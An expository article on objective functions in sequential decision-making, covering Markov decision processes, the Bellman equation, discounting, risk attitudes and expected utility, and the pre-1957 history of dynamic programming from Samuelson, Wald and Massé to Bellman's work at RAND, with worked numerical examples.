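# Objective functions in sequential decision-making, from dynamic programming to the reward hypothesis

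## States, policies and the number to be maximised

In a sequential decision problem, a decision-maker makes a series of choices, and each choice changes the circumstances of later ones. A retailer decides every night how much stock to order, a reservoir operator decides how much water to release, and a foraging animal decides whether to stay where it is or move on. The choice with the best immediate result can be a poor one, since it may leave the decision-maker in a bad position later.

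The standard mathematical treatment, which took shape in the 1950s, reduces each such problem to maximising one number. An *objective function*, or *criterion*, assigns a number to every possible way of behaving, and the best way is the one with the highest number. Operations research, economics and control engineering all rely on this treatment, as does reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from numerical feedback on its actions.

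### The model

The usual model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) builds it from five components. The planning horizon is the number of steps, which may be infinite. At each step the system is in some *state*, and the decision-maker picks an *action* from those available in that state. Transition probabilities specify how likely each next state is. The decision-maker also receives a *reward*, a single number that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. A cost is a negative reward.

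"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats this as a requirement on the state rather than a claim about the world. The state must include everything in the past that still affects the future. Bellman's *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957) gives the example of a machine with several sources of failure, where the chance of trouble from each source depends on how many items the machine has produced since that source was last examined. Knowing only that the machine is working is therefore not enough. Bellman's state is a list of these counts, one for each source, which makes the rest of the machine's history unnecessary.

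The *return* is the rewards of a whole run combined into one number, usually by adding them. If the run never ends the sum can be infinite, and then it is no use for ranking: earning 1 a step for ever and earning 2 a step for ever both come to infinity. The common remedy is a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

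With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Where the rewards are money, the factor works much like an interest rate. Puterman and Chan point out that discounting at 0.9 also ranks policies exactly as they would be ranked without discounting if the process had a one-in-ten chance of stopping after every step. They suggest this interpretation for foraging animals, which a predator may kill at any moment.

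A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state, but a policy may also choose between actions at random or take the whole history into account. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, an infinite horizon and discounting, some fixed mapping from states to actions does as well as any other policy.

The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state. It has a convenient property, which comes from the shape of the discounted sum: everything after the first term is itself a return, one step later, multiplied by γ. So the value of a state equals the reward expected now plus γ times the value expected of the next state. In symbols, for a policy π that picks action π(s) in state s,

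Vπ(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · [ R(s, π(s), s′) + γ Vπ(s′) ]

where P is the probability of moving to state s′, R is the reward for that move, and the sum runs over all possible next states. This is the *Bellman equation*, after Richard Bellman, who developed the method of dynamic programming around it at the RAND Corporation. For the best policy the equation takes a second form, with a maximum over the available actions a:

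V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the value of its best action, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever the action leads, assuming the decision-maker keeps choosing well. There is one such equation for each state. If the number of states is finite and γ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. A decision-maker who has that solution can choose well by looking only one step ahead, because V already includes the later consequences.

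### A machine that wears out

A much smaller version of Bellman's machine illustrates the equation. The machine is either good or worn. The owner of a good machine can only run it, which earns 10 and leaves it worn. The owner of a worn machine can run it, which earns 2 and leaves it worn, or repair it, which costs 4 and makes it good. The discount factor is 0.9, and nothing is random.

Only the worn state calls for a decision, so there are two fixed policies to compare. Running the worn machine for ever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9), which is 20. Repairing it whenever it is worn gives two equations:

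V(worn) = −4 + 0.9 × V(good)

V(good) = 10 + 0.9 × V(worn)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(worn) = 5 + 0.81 × V(worn), so V(worn) is 5/0.19, or about 26.3, and V(good) is about 33.7. Repairing is therefore the better policy. It also satisfies the Bellman equation with the maximum, because running the worn machine once more before going back to repairs is worth 2 + 0.9 × 26.3, or about 25.7, which is less than 26.3.

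An owner who considered only the next reward would never repair, since running brings 2 and repairing brings −4. That choice would be right with one step left before the factory closes. With two steps left, repairing and then running brings −4 + 9 = 5, while running twice brings 2 + 1.8 = 3.8.

### Three choices inside one number

Ranking the policies of an MDP requires a criterion. Puterman and Chan reserve the phrase "Markov decision problem" for an MDP with such a criterion. Specifying the criterion means choosing what to score at each step, how to combine the scores over time, and how to compare policies whose results depend on chance.

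The machine's owner measures results in money. If running a worn machine also spoils material or endangers the operator, the owner must either put a price on these effects and subtract it from the 2, or ignore them. Puterman and Chan give the example of a fantasy game in which an action may bring a sword, a shield and a vial of potion. The player assigns each item a numerical value, and must then be indifferent between any two collections with the same total. A score may also reward the wrong thing. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them and lose the game.

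The absolute size of the rewards matters little when the process never ends. In the machine example, adding 5 to every reward adds 50 to every value and changes no decision. But when a policy can affect how long the process lasts, adding a constant to every reward can reverse the objective. In a maze where every step before the exit gives a reward of −1, the best policy is to get out quickly. If 2 is added to every reward, each step inside earns 1, and the best policy is to stay in the maze.

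How the owner combines scores over time matters just as much. Repairing the worn machine beats running it for ever only if γ is above 0.75. At γ = 0.5, running is worth 4 and repairing about 1.3, with the same machine, prices and probabilities as before. The owner can also combine rewards in ways other than a discounted sum. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, compared three fixed paths through a toy environment and found that the sum, the mean and the maximum of the rewards could favour different paths. For the machine, repairing gives the higher average reward per step, 3 against 2, but an owner who judges a policy by its worst step will prefer to run the worn machine, because no step then brings less than 2, whereas each repair brings −4.

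Such alternatives have practical uses. In drug discovery, for example, the goal may be to find the best compound rather than to maximise the total quality of all the compounds tried. Many of these alternatives also keep the step-by-step structure that makes the Bellman equation work. Tang and colleagues show that a discounted maximum is the larger of the first reward and γ times the discounted maximum of the rest. Chance makes this harder, because the expected value of a maximum generally differs from the maximum of the expected values. An early method for such problems incorrectly treated the two as equal.

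The standard criterion takes the expected return, which makes the decision-maker *risk-neutral*, valuing 100 dollars for certain exactly as much as an even chance of 200 dollars or nothing. A decision-maker who values money by its square root prefers the certain sum, which scores 10 against about 7.1 for the gamble, while one who values it by its square prefers the gamble. Suppose a repair to the machine costs either nothing or 8, with equal chances, instead of a sure 4. The expected return from repairing is still 26.3. But if every repair happens to cost 8, repairing returns only about 5.3 from the worn state, so an owner who judges policies by their worst possible run will leave the machine worn, for a return of 20. Expectations weight outcomes only by likelihood, so the policy with the best expected return may still end in catastrophe on some runs. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual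 Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), a paper on one family of risk-averse methods, gives this as the general reason for departing from expectations.

People who work with MDPs often adopt the three standard answers (one scalar reward, a discounted sum, an expectation) together. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that convenience explains much of this. Rewards that depend only on the current step suit dynamic programming, and researchers have arguably chosen their rules for combining rewards to keep the computation simple. Convenience is a good reason to use these answers, but it hardly shows that they match what anybody wants. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, go further and call for long-lived learning systems that can revise how they trade off delays, competing objectives and risks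 as conditions and priorities change.

### Prescribing and describing

Two questions about objective functions are easily confused. The *prescriptive* question is whether a single objective is the right way to state what we want from a decision-maker. The *descriptive* question is whether an existing system, such as an animal, a firm or a trained program, behaves as if it had a single objective.

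Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. A foreman who repairs the machine every time it is worn behaves as if maximising a discounted sum with γ = 0.9. The same behaviour fits every discount factor above 0.75, as well as the long-run average. It also fits a foreman who has never calculated anything and just dislikes worn machines. Watching the foreman cannot show which of these is true, let alone whether the owner ought to want the machine repaired.

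The prescriptive question is disputed partly because a single number has worked so well. Sutton and Barto defend the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of one received number, and they can point to walking robots, mazes and board games. Critics doubt that everything people care about can be measured on one scale. Even if it can, there is a formal difficulty. Abel and Ho report a theorem that every finite environment has some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward depending only on the current step can reproduce.

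Suppose the machine's owner wants to repair it exactly once and, when it wears out again, run it worn for ever. No reward that depends only on the two states and their actions can make this the uniquely best policy. The machine is in the same state before the repair as when it has worn out again, so if running it for ever is best after the repair, it was at least as good as repairing it before. To make the policy uniquely best, the owner would have to add a record of past repairs to the state.

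The first problems for expected utility theory as a description of behaviour came from experiments on people. The theory holds that people choose as if they gave each outcome a utility, weighted it by its probability and maximised the total. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed two pairs of gambles. The first pair offers either a certain 1 million dollars or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second pair offers either an 11 per cent chance of 1 million or a 10 per cent chance of 5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first pair and the chance of 5 million in the second. No assignment of utilities is consistent with both choices. If the utility of nothing is set at zero, the first choice implies that 0.11 times the utility of 1 million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of 5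 million, and the second choice implies the reverse.

In a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky, 17 of 29 subjects chose this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017). The entry reports that expected utility still has wide support as an account of how people should choose, but researchers no longer generally accept it as an account of how people actually choose.

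The Allais choices are inconsistent with maximising expected utility, but a person who makes them may still be maximising some other quantity. Weighted utility theory, one of the replacements, multiplies each term of the expected utility formula by an extra weight that depends on the outcome. It accommodates the Allais choices and still ranks gambles by a single quantity. But a more flexible formula rules out less behaviour, so a good fit is weaker evidence that anyone is maximising anything.

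## How economics, statistics and logistics settled on one criterion before 1951

Bellman built dynamic programming in the early 1950s largely from existing ideas. Economists already had a formula for adding up satisfaction over time and a theorem about choice under risk. Statisticians had learned to measure losses from mistakes and the cost of gathering information in the same unit. A French engineer had used similar reasoning to manage water, and a group of American economists had used it to manage supplies.

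### Satisfaction over time

The discounted sum entered modern economics in 1937 with Paul Samuelson's "A Note on Measurement of Utility". Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure utility and used choices over time as a means to that end. Purchases at various prices reveal which goods a person prefers, but not how strongly. Samuelson therefore imagined giving someone a sum of money to spend over a fixed period, with interest on whatever remained unspent, and watching how they spread it out. The person supposedly maximises

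J = ∫₀ᵇ U(x(t)) e^(−πt) dt

where x(t) is the rate of spending at time t, U is the satisfaction it brings, b is the length of the period and π is a constant discount rate. Over one unit of time the discount factor is e^(−π). At the best plan, marginal utility (the satisfaction from a little more spending) follows

U′(x(t)) = λ e^((π−r)t)

where r is the interest rate and λ is a constant that depends on the sum available.

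Suppose a person plans spending year by year, discounts satisfaction at 5 per cent a year and earns 10 per cent on savings. If the person spends 20 in the first year and 22 in the second, extra money at a spending level of 22 must be worth 1.05/1.10, or about 95 per cent, of what it is worth at 20. Spending in later years gives more points on the marginal utility curve, and adding up marginal utilities gives U itself, apart from its unit and zero point. The experiment can also measure the discount rate, which equals the interest rate at which the person spends the same amount every year.

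Samuelson had serious doubts about this model, calling it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such an integral. The formula makes satisfaction at each moment depend only on spending at that moment, but a diner may value the first course differently if a second is coming. (The rewards of an MDP carry a similar restriction.) The constant discount rate is also a strong assumption. Someone indifferent between 1,000 euros today and 1,100 in a year must also be indifferent between the same amounts five and six years from now. But a constant rate has an advantage, as Samuelson noticed, because a person who reconsiders the plan at every moment, discounting from the new date, will still stick to it.

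Samuelson also denied that utility in this sense had any connection to welfare. So the 1937 paper did not present discounted utility as an established description of behaviour or as a standard for policy. Economists had no axioms for it until Tjalling Koopmans supplied some in 1960.

The discount rate is hard to interpret even if the formula fits. Fievet cites a 1982 theorem by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein, which implies that many combinations of discount rate and utility function can fit the same choices between dated payments. A person indifferent between 100 now and 110 in a year may value money in proportion to its amount and divide by 1.1 for a year's delay, or value it in proportion to the square of its amount and divide by 1.21. Samuelson's experiment avoids this ambiguity only by assuming that satisfactions at different dates add up.

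### Utility under risk

The case for taking expectations came from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944; the second edition of 1947 added the proof). They considered a person choosing between lotteries, each of which gives various outcomes with known probabilities. Textbooks usually state their conditions as four axioms:

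- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then the person likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which a p chance of A and otherwise C is exactly as good as B.
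- *Independence*: if the person prefers A to B, the person also prefers a p chance of A and otherwise C to a p chance of B and otherwise C, for every C and every p above 0. Indifference carries over in the same way.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u.

When there are finitely many outcomes, the construction assigns the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. By continuity, each outcome in between is as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with some probability p and the worst otherwise, and that p is its utility. Suppose the outcomes are nothing, 1 million dollars and 5 million, and the person is indifferent between a certain 1 million and a 90 per cent chance of 5 million. Then 1 million has a utility of 0.9. By independence, the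 person can replace 1 million in any lottery with this equivalent chance, so a coin toss for 1 million is as good as a 45 per cent chance of 5 million. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

The numbers are unique up to scale and zero point, so any other function that works has the form au + b, with a above 0. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. We can meaningfully say that one difference in utility is twice another, but not that one outcome is twice as good as another. The theorem also does not allow comparisons between people.

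The Allais choices violate the independence axiom. The two pairs of gambles differ only in an 89 per cent chance that both options in a pair share, which yields 1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Independence requires that this shared part not affect the choice. Continuity is also a substantive assumption. It excludes a person who would not accept even the smallest risk of death for an extra dollar, and so ensures that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

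The theorem applies to whole outcomes, such as complete runs of a process, and does not imply that the utility of a run is the sum of the utilities of its steps. That requires a separate assumption, such as Samuelson's. The two kinds of utility also measure different things. Fievet notes that utility derived from lotteries reflects attitudes to risk rather than intensity of desire. An expected discounted sum of utilities uses one function for both risk and time, so a person's willingness to gamble also determines how willing they are to shift spending between dates.

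### Charging for errors and observations

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked on the inspection of military supplies, where testing an item could mean destroying it. Inspectors usually tested a fixed number of items and then decided whether to accept the batch. In Wald's *sequential analysis*, the inspector decides after every item whether to accept the batch, reject it or test another item. Wald's test compares how probable the results so far would be if the batch were bad with how probable they would be if it were good. The inspector stops when the ratio of the two probabilities passes an upper or a lower limit.

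Those limits came from the error rates the inspector would tolerate. The next step was to assign losses to errors. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered losses from wrong final decisions together with the cost of experimentation. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), working at RAND, used both to characterise the best stopping rule in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, credits their paper with the general structure for learning optimally from data that arrive one piece at a time.

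For example, an inspector has a batch of shells that is equally likely to be good or bad. One shell in five fails if the batch is good, and four in five fail if it is bad. Accepting a bad batch or rejecting a good one costs 100, and firing a shell to test it costs 4. With these numbers, the inspector only needs to know the number of failures minus the number of passes so far.

If the two are level, stopping means guessing, with an expected loss of 50. With a lead of one, the chance of being wrong is one in five and the expected loss from stopping is 20. With a lead of two it is 1 in 17, for a loss of about 5.9. From a lead of one, the next shell extends the lead with probability 0.68 and otherwise brings the count back to level. Writing V(n) for the lowest expected loss from a lead of n, the inspector has to solve

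V(0) = min{ 50, 4 + V(1) }

V(1) = min{ 20, 4 + 0.68 × V(2) + 0.32 × V(0) }

At a lead of two, another test costs more than it is worth, so V(2) is 5.9. This gives V(1) of about 13.6 and V(0) of about 17.6. The best rule is to keep firing until one result leads by two. If each test cost 10, the inspector should fire one shell and go by the result, and if it cost 40, the inspector should guess without firing any.

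These equations have the same form as Bellman's, but they minimize losses instead of maximizing rewards. The state is what the inspector has learned about the batch rather than its physical condition. Blackwell and colleagues first limited the number of observations, so that they could find the best procedure by working backward from the last one, and then removed the limit.

Blackwell and colleagues began with a loss that is a known function of the action and the true state, so the common unit for costs had to come from outside the theory. In the example, the cost of a test is relatively easy to find, since it is mostly a shell and some labour. It is much harder to say what a gun crew loses by receiving a batch of duds, or how many good batches to throw away to prevent that. The best rule depends on the ratio of these costs.

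To minimise the average loss, the inspector also needs the probability, before any test, that the batch is bad. The resulting rule is a *Bayes* solution. Without such probabilities, one could instead follow Wald and minimise the largest expected loss over all possible states, which gives the *minimax* solution. So statisticians had combined all the costs in one loss but still had two ways of comparing rules.

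### Coal as a measure of water

Pierre Massé was an engineer with a French hydroelectric company when France went to war with Germany in September 1939. Coal was very scarce, and the managers of the electricity network had to decide every month how much water to release from their reservoirs. Releasing water saved coal immediately, but keeping it might save more later. The historian Judy Klein describes in *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization* (2007) how Massé turned this decision into a mathematical problem, which he published in *Application des probabilités en chaîne à l'hydrologie statistique* (1944).

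Massé's rule compares two marginal values. Ignoring any rain during the month, let X be the water in the reservoir, q the amount released and Y = X − q the amount kept. If U(q) is the value of the power from the release and S(Y) is the expected future value of the remaining water, the manager wants the largest total U(q) + S(Y). At the best release, shifting a little water from one use to the other makes no difference, so

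U′(q) = S′(Y)

The manager should release more water if the last unit released is worth more than the last unit kept, and less if it is worth less. The two values may remain unequal when the reservoir is full or empty.

S is hard to find because it depends on future rain, future demand and the manager's own later decisions. Massé worked backwards from an assumed value for water at some distant date. He found the best release in the month before, used that to value the water at the start of that month, and continued back to the present. The assumed final value matters less with each step back. Because the inflow was uncertain, the solution had to be a policy, meaning a rule that gives the release for each level of the reservoir.

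The shortage led the managers to use a common unit, the kilowatt-hour that would have to come from coal. Klein explains that they did so because France had no internal coal market whose prices could guide them. Massé did not discount these kilowatt-hours, so one saved in March counted as much as one saved in November.

Coal was a less useful measure of the harm from a power cut. The hardest decision came at the end of summer, before an autumn that was wet about three years in four. Suppose releasing a unit of water saves one tonne of coal now. If the autumn is wet, the reservoir will overflow anyway, and a unit kept will be worth nothing. Keeping it is therefore better only if it would be worth more than four tonnes in a dry autumn. Coal plants hardly differ that much in efficiency, so the main reason to keep the water has to be the harm from a power cut. But a power cut happens when the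 reservoirs are empty and the coal plants are already running at their limit, so no amount of coal could replace the missing power. Massé's calculation took the penalty for shortage as given.

In a 1946 passage that Klein reproduces, Massé wrote that the method applied regardless of who held the reserves or how they measured utilities and costs.

### A price for running out

Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak reasoned similarly in the summer of 1950, at a logistics conference at RAND. They discovered Massé's work only after finishing their own paper. Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, cites an estimate that the US Navy, which had organised the conference, was keeping records on more than three million kinds of item by 1953. Klein emphasises that the armed forces, like the French network, had to allocate scarce goods without market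 prices to guide them.

Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, assumed that the holder of a stock maximises expected "net utility". For a business, profit is a convenient approximation. A hospital or a navy can usually calculate its spending, but it has to put its own approximate money value on its work. They suggested that the headquarters of a larger organisation could announce "intrinsic prices", chosen so that each branch would serve the whole by maximising its own net revenue at those prices. They cited von Neumann and Morgenstern for the existence of numerical utilities. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to someone who already has consistent preferences, and headquarters would still have to work out what its preferences were.

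The hardest item to price was an empty shelf. Arrow and colleagues defined a *depletion penalty*, the amount the organisation would be willing to pay to meet the demand it could not satisfy. In the simplest case the penalty is a fixed amount A, however large the shortfall, and buying and storing one more unit costs m. If f is the probability density of demand, an extra unit reduces the chance of running out by about f(S) when the stock is S. The best stock S* therefore satisfies

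f(S*) = m/A

on the falling side of the demand curve, where the saving A × f(S) just equals the cost of the extra unit.

Earlier writers had avoided the penalty by choosing an acceptable probability of running out. Arrow and colleagues objected that any such choice contains an implicit judgment of the damage from running out, which their penalty made explicit. But they admitted that outside business one could estimate the penalty only roughly, and they recommended checking it against the probability it implied. An officer who cannot put a figure on the damage may still know how often is too often to run out. If demand is roughly normal and the unit of quantity is its standard deviation, a penalty of 100 times m leads to running out about 0.3 per cent of the time, and one of 10 times m about 5 per cent.

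If the penalty for a shortage has more than one part, an observer cannot work it out from the stock level, even knowing that the stock is optimal. Arrow and colleagues calculated that holding three standard deviations more than average demand is optimal if a shortage carries a fixed penalty of 228 times the marginal cost, or if instead each missing unit costs 740 times the marginal cost. It is also optimal for a range of combinations in between.

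A business's disappointed customers may stop coming, which lowers future demand. If the business includes this effect in its model, it needs no separate penalty, but it must forecast how many customers will leave. The Navy had no comparable market in which to observe the damage.

In the main model the stock carries over from one period to the next. The manager follows a common business rule with two numbers: when the stock falls to s or below, order enough to bring it up to S. If l(y) is the expected loss in a period that begins with stock y, and L(y) is the expected discounted loss from then on, then

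L(y) = l(y) + γ E[L(y′)]

where y′ is the stock at the start of the next period. The loss includes a fixed cost K for each order, a storage cost c per unit and the penalty A. A firm can take γ from the market rate of interest, whereas a nonprofit agency has to choose it. Arrow and colleagues also showed that one can do without discounting by minimising the average loss per period in the long run.

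They worked through one case of this average-loss problem, in which demand per period is exponentially distributed with a mean of one unit. The gap between S and s is then √(2K/c), regardless of the penalty. With c = 1 and K = 8, the gap is 4. If the penalty is 100, the best rule is to reorder when the stock falls to about 3 and refill it to about 7. If the penalty is 1,000, the two levels are about 5.3 and 9.3. Multiplying the penalty by ten raises both levels by 2.3 periods' average demand, so a rough estimate of the penalty may be good enough to set stock levels.

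Arrow and colleagues' equation gives the loss from a rule that is already fixed, as the first form of the Bellman equation does. They then minimised the loss over the rule's two numbers, S and s, but did not ask whether another kind of rule might do better. Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that the two-number rule is optimal under certain conditions on the costs. By then Bellman had generalised the method by putting the choice of action inside the equation, so that solving it could determine the form of the rule.

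## Bellman's dynamic programming at RAND, 1949 to 1957

Richard Bellman was a Stanford mathematician with a growing interest in number theory when he began spending summers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US Air Force paid to study long-range air warfare. In 1949 he asked a colleague, Ed Paxson, what RAND was interested in, and Paxson suggested working on multistage decision processes. Bellman tells the story in his autobiography, and Dreyfus reprinted long passages of it in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (2002).

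Paxson was planning for nuclear war. Atomic bombs and the material for making them were scarce, and the material had no market price to guide its use. According to Klein, Paxson in 1950 described the planners' problem as choosing the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in an initial strike, given a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed four-year budget. The Air Force criticised RAND's approach, and in 1951 RAND turned to campaigns of several strikes. This made the problem sequential, since a bomber lost on one mission cannot fly the next. Bellman worked on it that summer, and in 1952 he left his post at Stanford to join RAND full time.

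### The name

Bellman's well-known account of the name "dynamic programming" cannot be quite right. He says he chose it in the autumn of 1950 to hide the fact that he was doing mathematics. The Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, supposedly turned red with anger at the word "research", so Bellman wanted a name that nobody in Washington could object to. "Programming" was already a military word for planning. He added "dynamic" because the processes unfolded over time and because he thought the word could not be used as an insult.

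Wilson became Secretary of Defense only in 1953, but Bellman had already used the name in "On the Theory of Dynamic Programming", published in August 1952. Wilson therefore probably had nothing to do with the choice. Bellman's autobiography came out in 1984, more than thirty years after the events, and he may have combined two separate memories.

His explanations from the 1950s are less colourful. Bellman (1953), in *Some Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, says that "programming" was then the popular term for such planning problems and that "dynamic" emphasises the importance of time. Bellman (1957), in the preface to *Dynamic Programming*, adds that "multi-stage decision processes" was a rather formidable phrase. These explanations fit the dates and are probably more accurate.

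### The recursion without chance

Bellman gave a general derivation of his method in an address to the American Mathematical Society, *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, printed in 1954. At any time the system is in a state p, which is a list of numbers. The decision-maker picks one of several decisions, and decision k changes the state from p to Tₖ(p). The process ends after N decisions, and the decision-maker wants to maximize a function R of the final state.

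This set-up already settles a good deal about the objective. R is a scalar function, so it gives each final state one number, however many quantities the state contains. It is also fixed in advance. Bellman defines an optimal policy as the most advantageous one according to "some preassigned criterion", and the address does not discuss where the criterion comes from. (He later doubted that anyone could state one precisely for the problems of a whole society.)

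A sum of rewards fits this scheme, although R depends only on the final state. In the 1953 paper, Bellman considers an investor who divides money between two uses at every stage and collects a return from each. He includes the return collected so far in the state, so maximising the total return means maximising one component of the final state.

The obvious way to solve such a problem is to list every sequence of decisions and pick the best, but ten options at each of ten stages make 10 billion sequences. Bellman objected that this calculation produces far more information than anyone needs. The decision-maker only has to know the best decision for the present state, and can leave the next decision until the next state arrives.

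Let f_N(p) be the best final value that the decision-maker can reach from state p with N decisions left. With one decision left, the solution is simply to try each option:

f₁(p) = maxₖ R(Tₖ(p))

With N decisions left, choosing k leads to the state Tₖ(p) with N − 1 decisions left. The best final value from there is f_{N−1}(Tₖ(p)), by definition. The decision-maker should therefore choose the k that makes this number as large as possible:

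f_N(p) = maxₖ f_{N−1}(Tₖ(p))

Starting from f₁, one can calculate f₂, then f₃, and so on. If the system has 1,000 possible states, ten stages with ten options each require 100,000 evaluations instead of 10 billion.

The step from f_{N−1} to f_N depends on what Bellman called the *principle of optimality*. Whatever the initial state and the first decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal from the state that the first decision produces. If a policy reaches some state after one decision and ends with a final value of 50, but different decisions from that state would reach 60, then switching to them improves the whole policy, so the original policy was not optimal.

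This argument assumes that an improvement in the continuation always improves the whole. This holds here because R depends only on where the process ends. Bellman did not state general conditions for it, and other mathematicians later worked them out. When his colleague Oliver Gross complained that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman replied, "Of course not. It's not even precise." He thought a good principle should guide the intuition.

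### The same criterion after every move

Bellman identified the crucial property of the objective in a 1951 RAND memorandum, before he had named the principle. In a passage that Klein reproduces, he requires that after any number of initial operations, the decision-maker optimises from the current state by the same criterion as before. He says this matters because it allows one to describe a whole optimal sequence by its best first moves and to write the problem as a recurrence, which helps with both theory and computation.

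This property allows f to appear on both sides of the equation above, because the problem that remains after the first decision is the original problem with a new starting state and one fewer stage.

Not every objective has this property. Suppose that someone values today's satisfaction in full and all later satisfaction at half. On Monday, a benefit of 10 on Wednesday counts as 5 and a benefit of 12 on Thursday counts as 6, so the person plans to wait for Thursday. On Wednesday, the benefits count as 10 and 6, so the person takes the 10. The plan that was optimal on Monday is no longer optimal by Wednesday's standard. As Samuelson had noticed, a constant discount rate avoids this conflict.

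Bellman was describing a class of problems he could solve, so the property is a mathematical condition on those problems. He did not argue that people's aims stay the same as they act, or that they should.

### An agreement to use averages

If the result of a decision is uncertain, decision k no longer leads to a single state. It leads to various states with various probabilities, and the same policy may end well or badly. Bellman remarks that it is then generally meaningless to speak of maximising the return. Instead, he says, we "must agree" to judge each policy by an average of R over the possible final states. Writing Pₖ(z | p) for the probability that decision k changes p to z, the recursion becomes

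f_N(p) = maxₖ Σ_z Pₖ(z | p) f_{N−1}(z)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. Bellman writes it as an integral, to allow for a continuous range of outcomes. The deterministic equation is the special case in which one state has probability 1.

As with Massé's reservoirs, the solution now has to be a rule rather than a fixed list of decisions. Solving the recursion produces such a rule because it means finding the best k for each p.

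The word "agree" is apt because the recursion does not require the decision-maker to care about averages. Bellman does not appeal to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which he could have used to argue for averaging utilities. In *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1953), he says that when returns are uncertain, one can speak only of maximising the average of some function of the return, and he calls the expected return the "simplest measure" of this kind.

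The agreement still allows many objectives, since R can be any function. If R is 1 when a gambler ends solvent and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of avoiding ruin. One example in the 1954 address is a game in which two players try to bankrupt each other, with one maximising the probability of ruin and the other minimising it.

### Two gold mines

In Bellman's favourite example, a person owns two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one mining machine. At each stage the owner chooses which mine to use the machine in. In Anaconda, there is a probability p that the machine extracts a fraction r of the remaining gold and keeps working. Otherwise it extracts nothing and breaks down for good. In Bonanza the corresponding values are q and s. The owner wants to maximize the expected amount of gold mined before the machine breaks.

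Klein explains that the gold-mining problem was an unclassified version of the bombing problem that Bellman worked on in 1951. The machine represents a bomber carrying an atomic bomb, the mines represent two targets, and the gold represents the damage to them. Bellman confirmed in his recollections that the equation came from "multi-strike analysis". The rule that a broken machine yields no gold also has a military counterpart. Edward Quade, who directed the study, recalled that it gave no credit for whatever a bomb destroyed if the bomber was shot down short of its target.

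Let f(x, y) be the best expected yield when Anaconda holds x and Bonanza holds y. If there is no limit on the number of operations,

f(x, y) = max{ p[rx + f((1 − r)x, y)], q[sy + f(x, (1 − s)y)] }

Suppose that Anaconda (A) holds 100, with p = 0.8 and r = 0.3, and Bonanza (B) holds 120, with q = 0.6 and s = 0.5. Using the machine once brings an average of 0.8 × 30 = 24 in A and 0.6 × 60 = 36 in B. B is therefore the better choice if the owner can use the machine only once, but the mine with the larger immediate expected gain is not necessarily the best first choice if the machine can be used again.

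With two operations, the order matters. Starting with A gives 0.8 × (30 + 36) = 52.8, because after a success the owner can still go to B for an expected 36. Starting with B gives 0.6 × (60 + 24) = 50.4. Using the machine twice in the same mine is worse, yielding 46.8 in B and about 37.4 in A. The owner should start with A because the machine is more likely to survive there and still be usable in B.

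Bellman and Lehman (1953), in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, prove a general rule by comparing the two orders. Both leave the same amounts in the mines, and the machine survives both operations with probability pq in either case. Everything after the second operation is therefore worth the same, and only the first two yields differ:

A then B: prx + pqsy

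B then A: qsy + pqrx

A then B is better when prx(1 − q) is greater than qsy(1 − p). Dividing both sides by (1 − p)(1 − q) separates the two mines, and A should come first if

prx/(1 − p) > qsy/(1 − q)

Each side is an index, the expected gain from one operation divided by the probability that the operation destroys the machine. In the example, A's index is 24/0.2 = 120 and B's is 36/0.4 = 90. After one success in A, A's index falls to 84, so the owner should switch to B. If the machine keeps surviving, the best sequence begins A, B, A, A, B.

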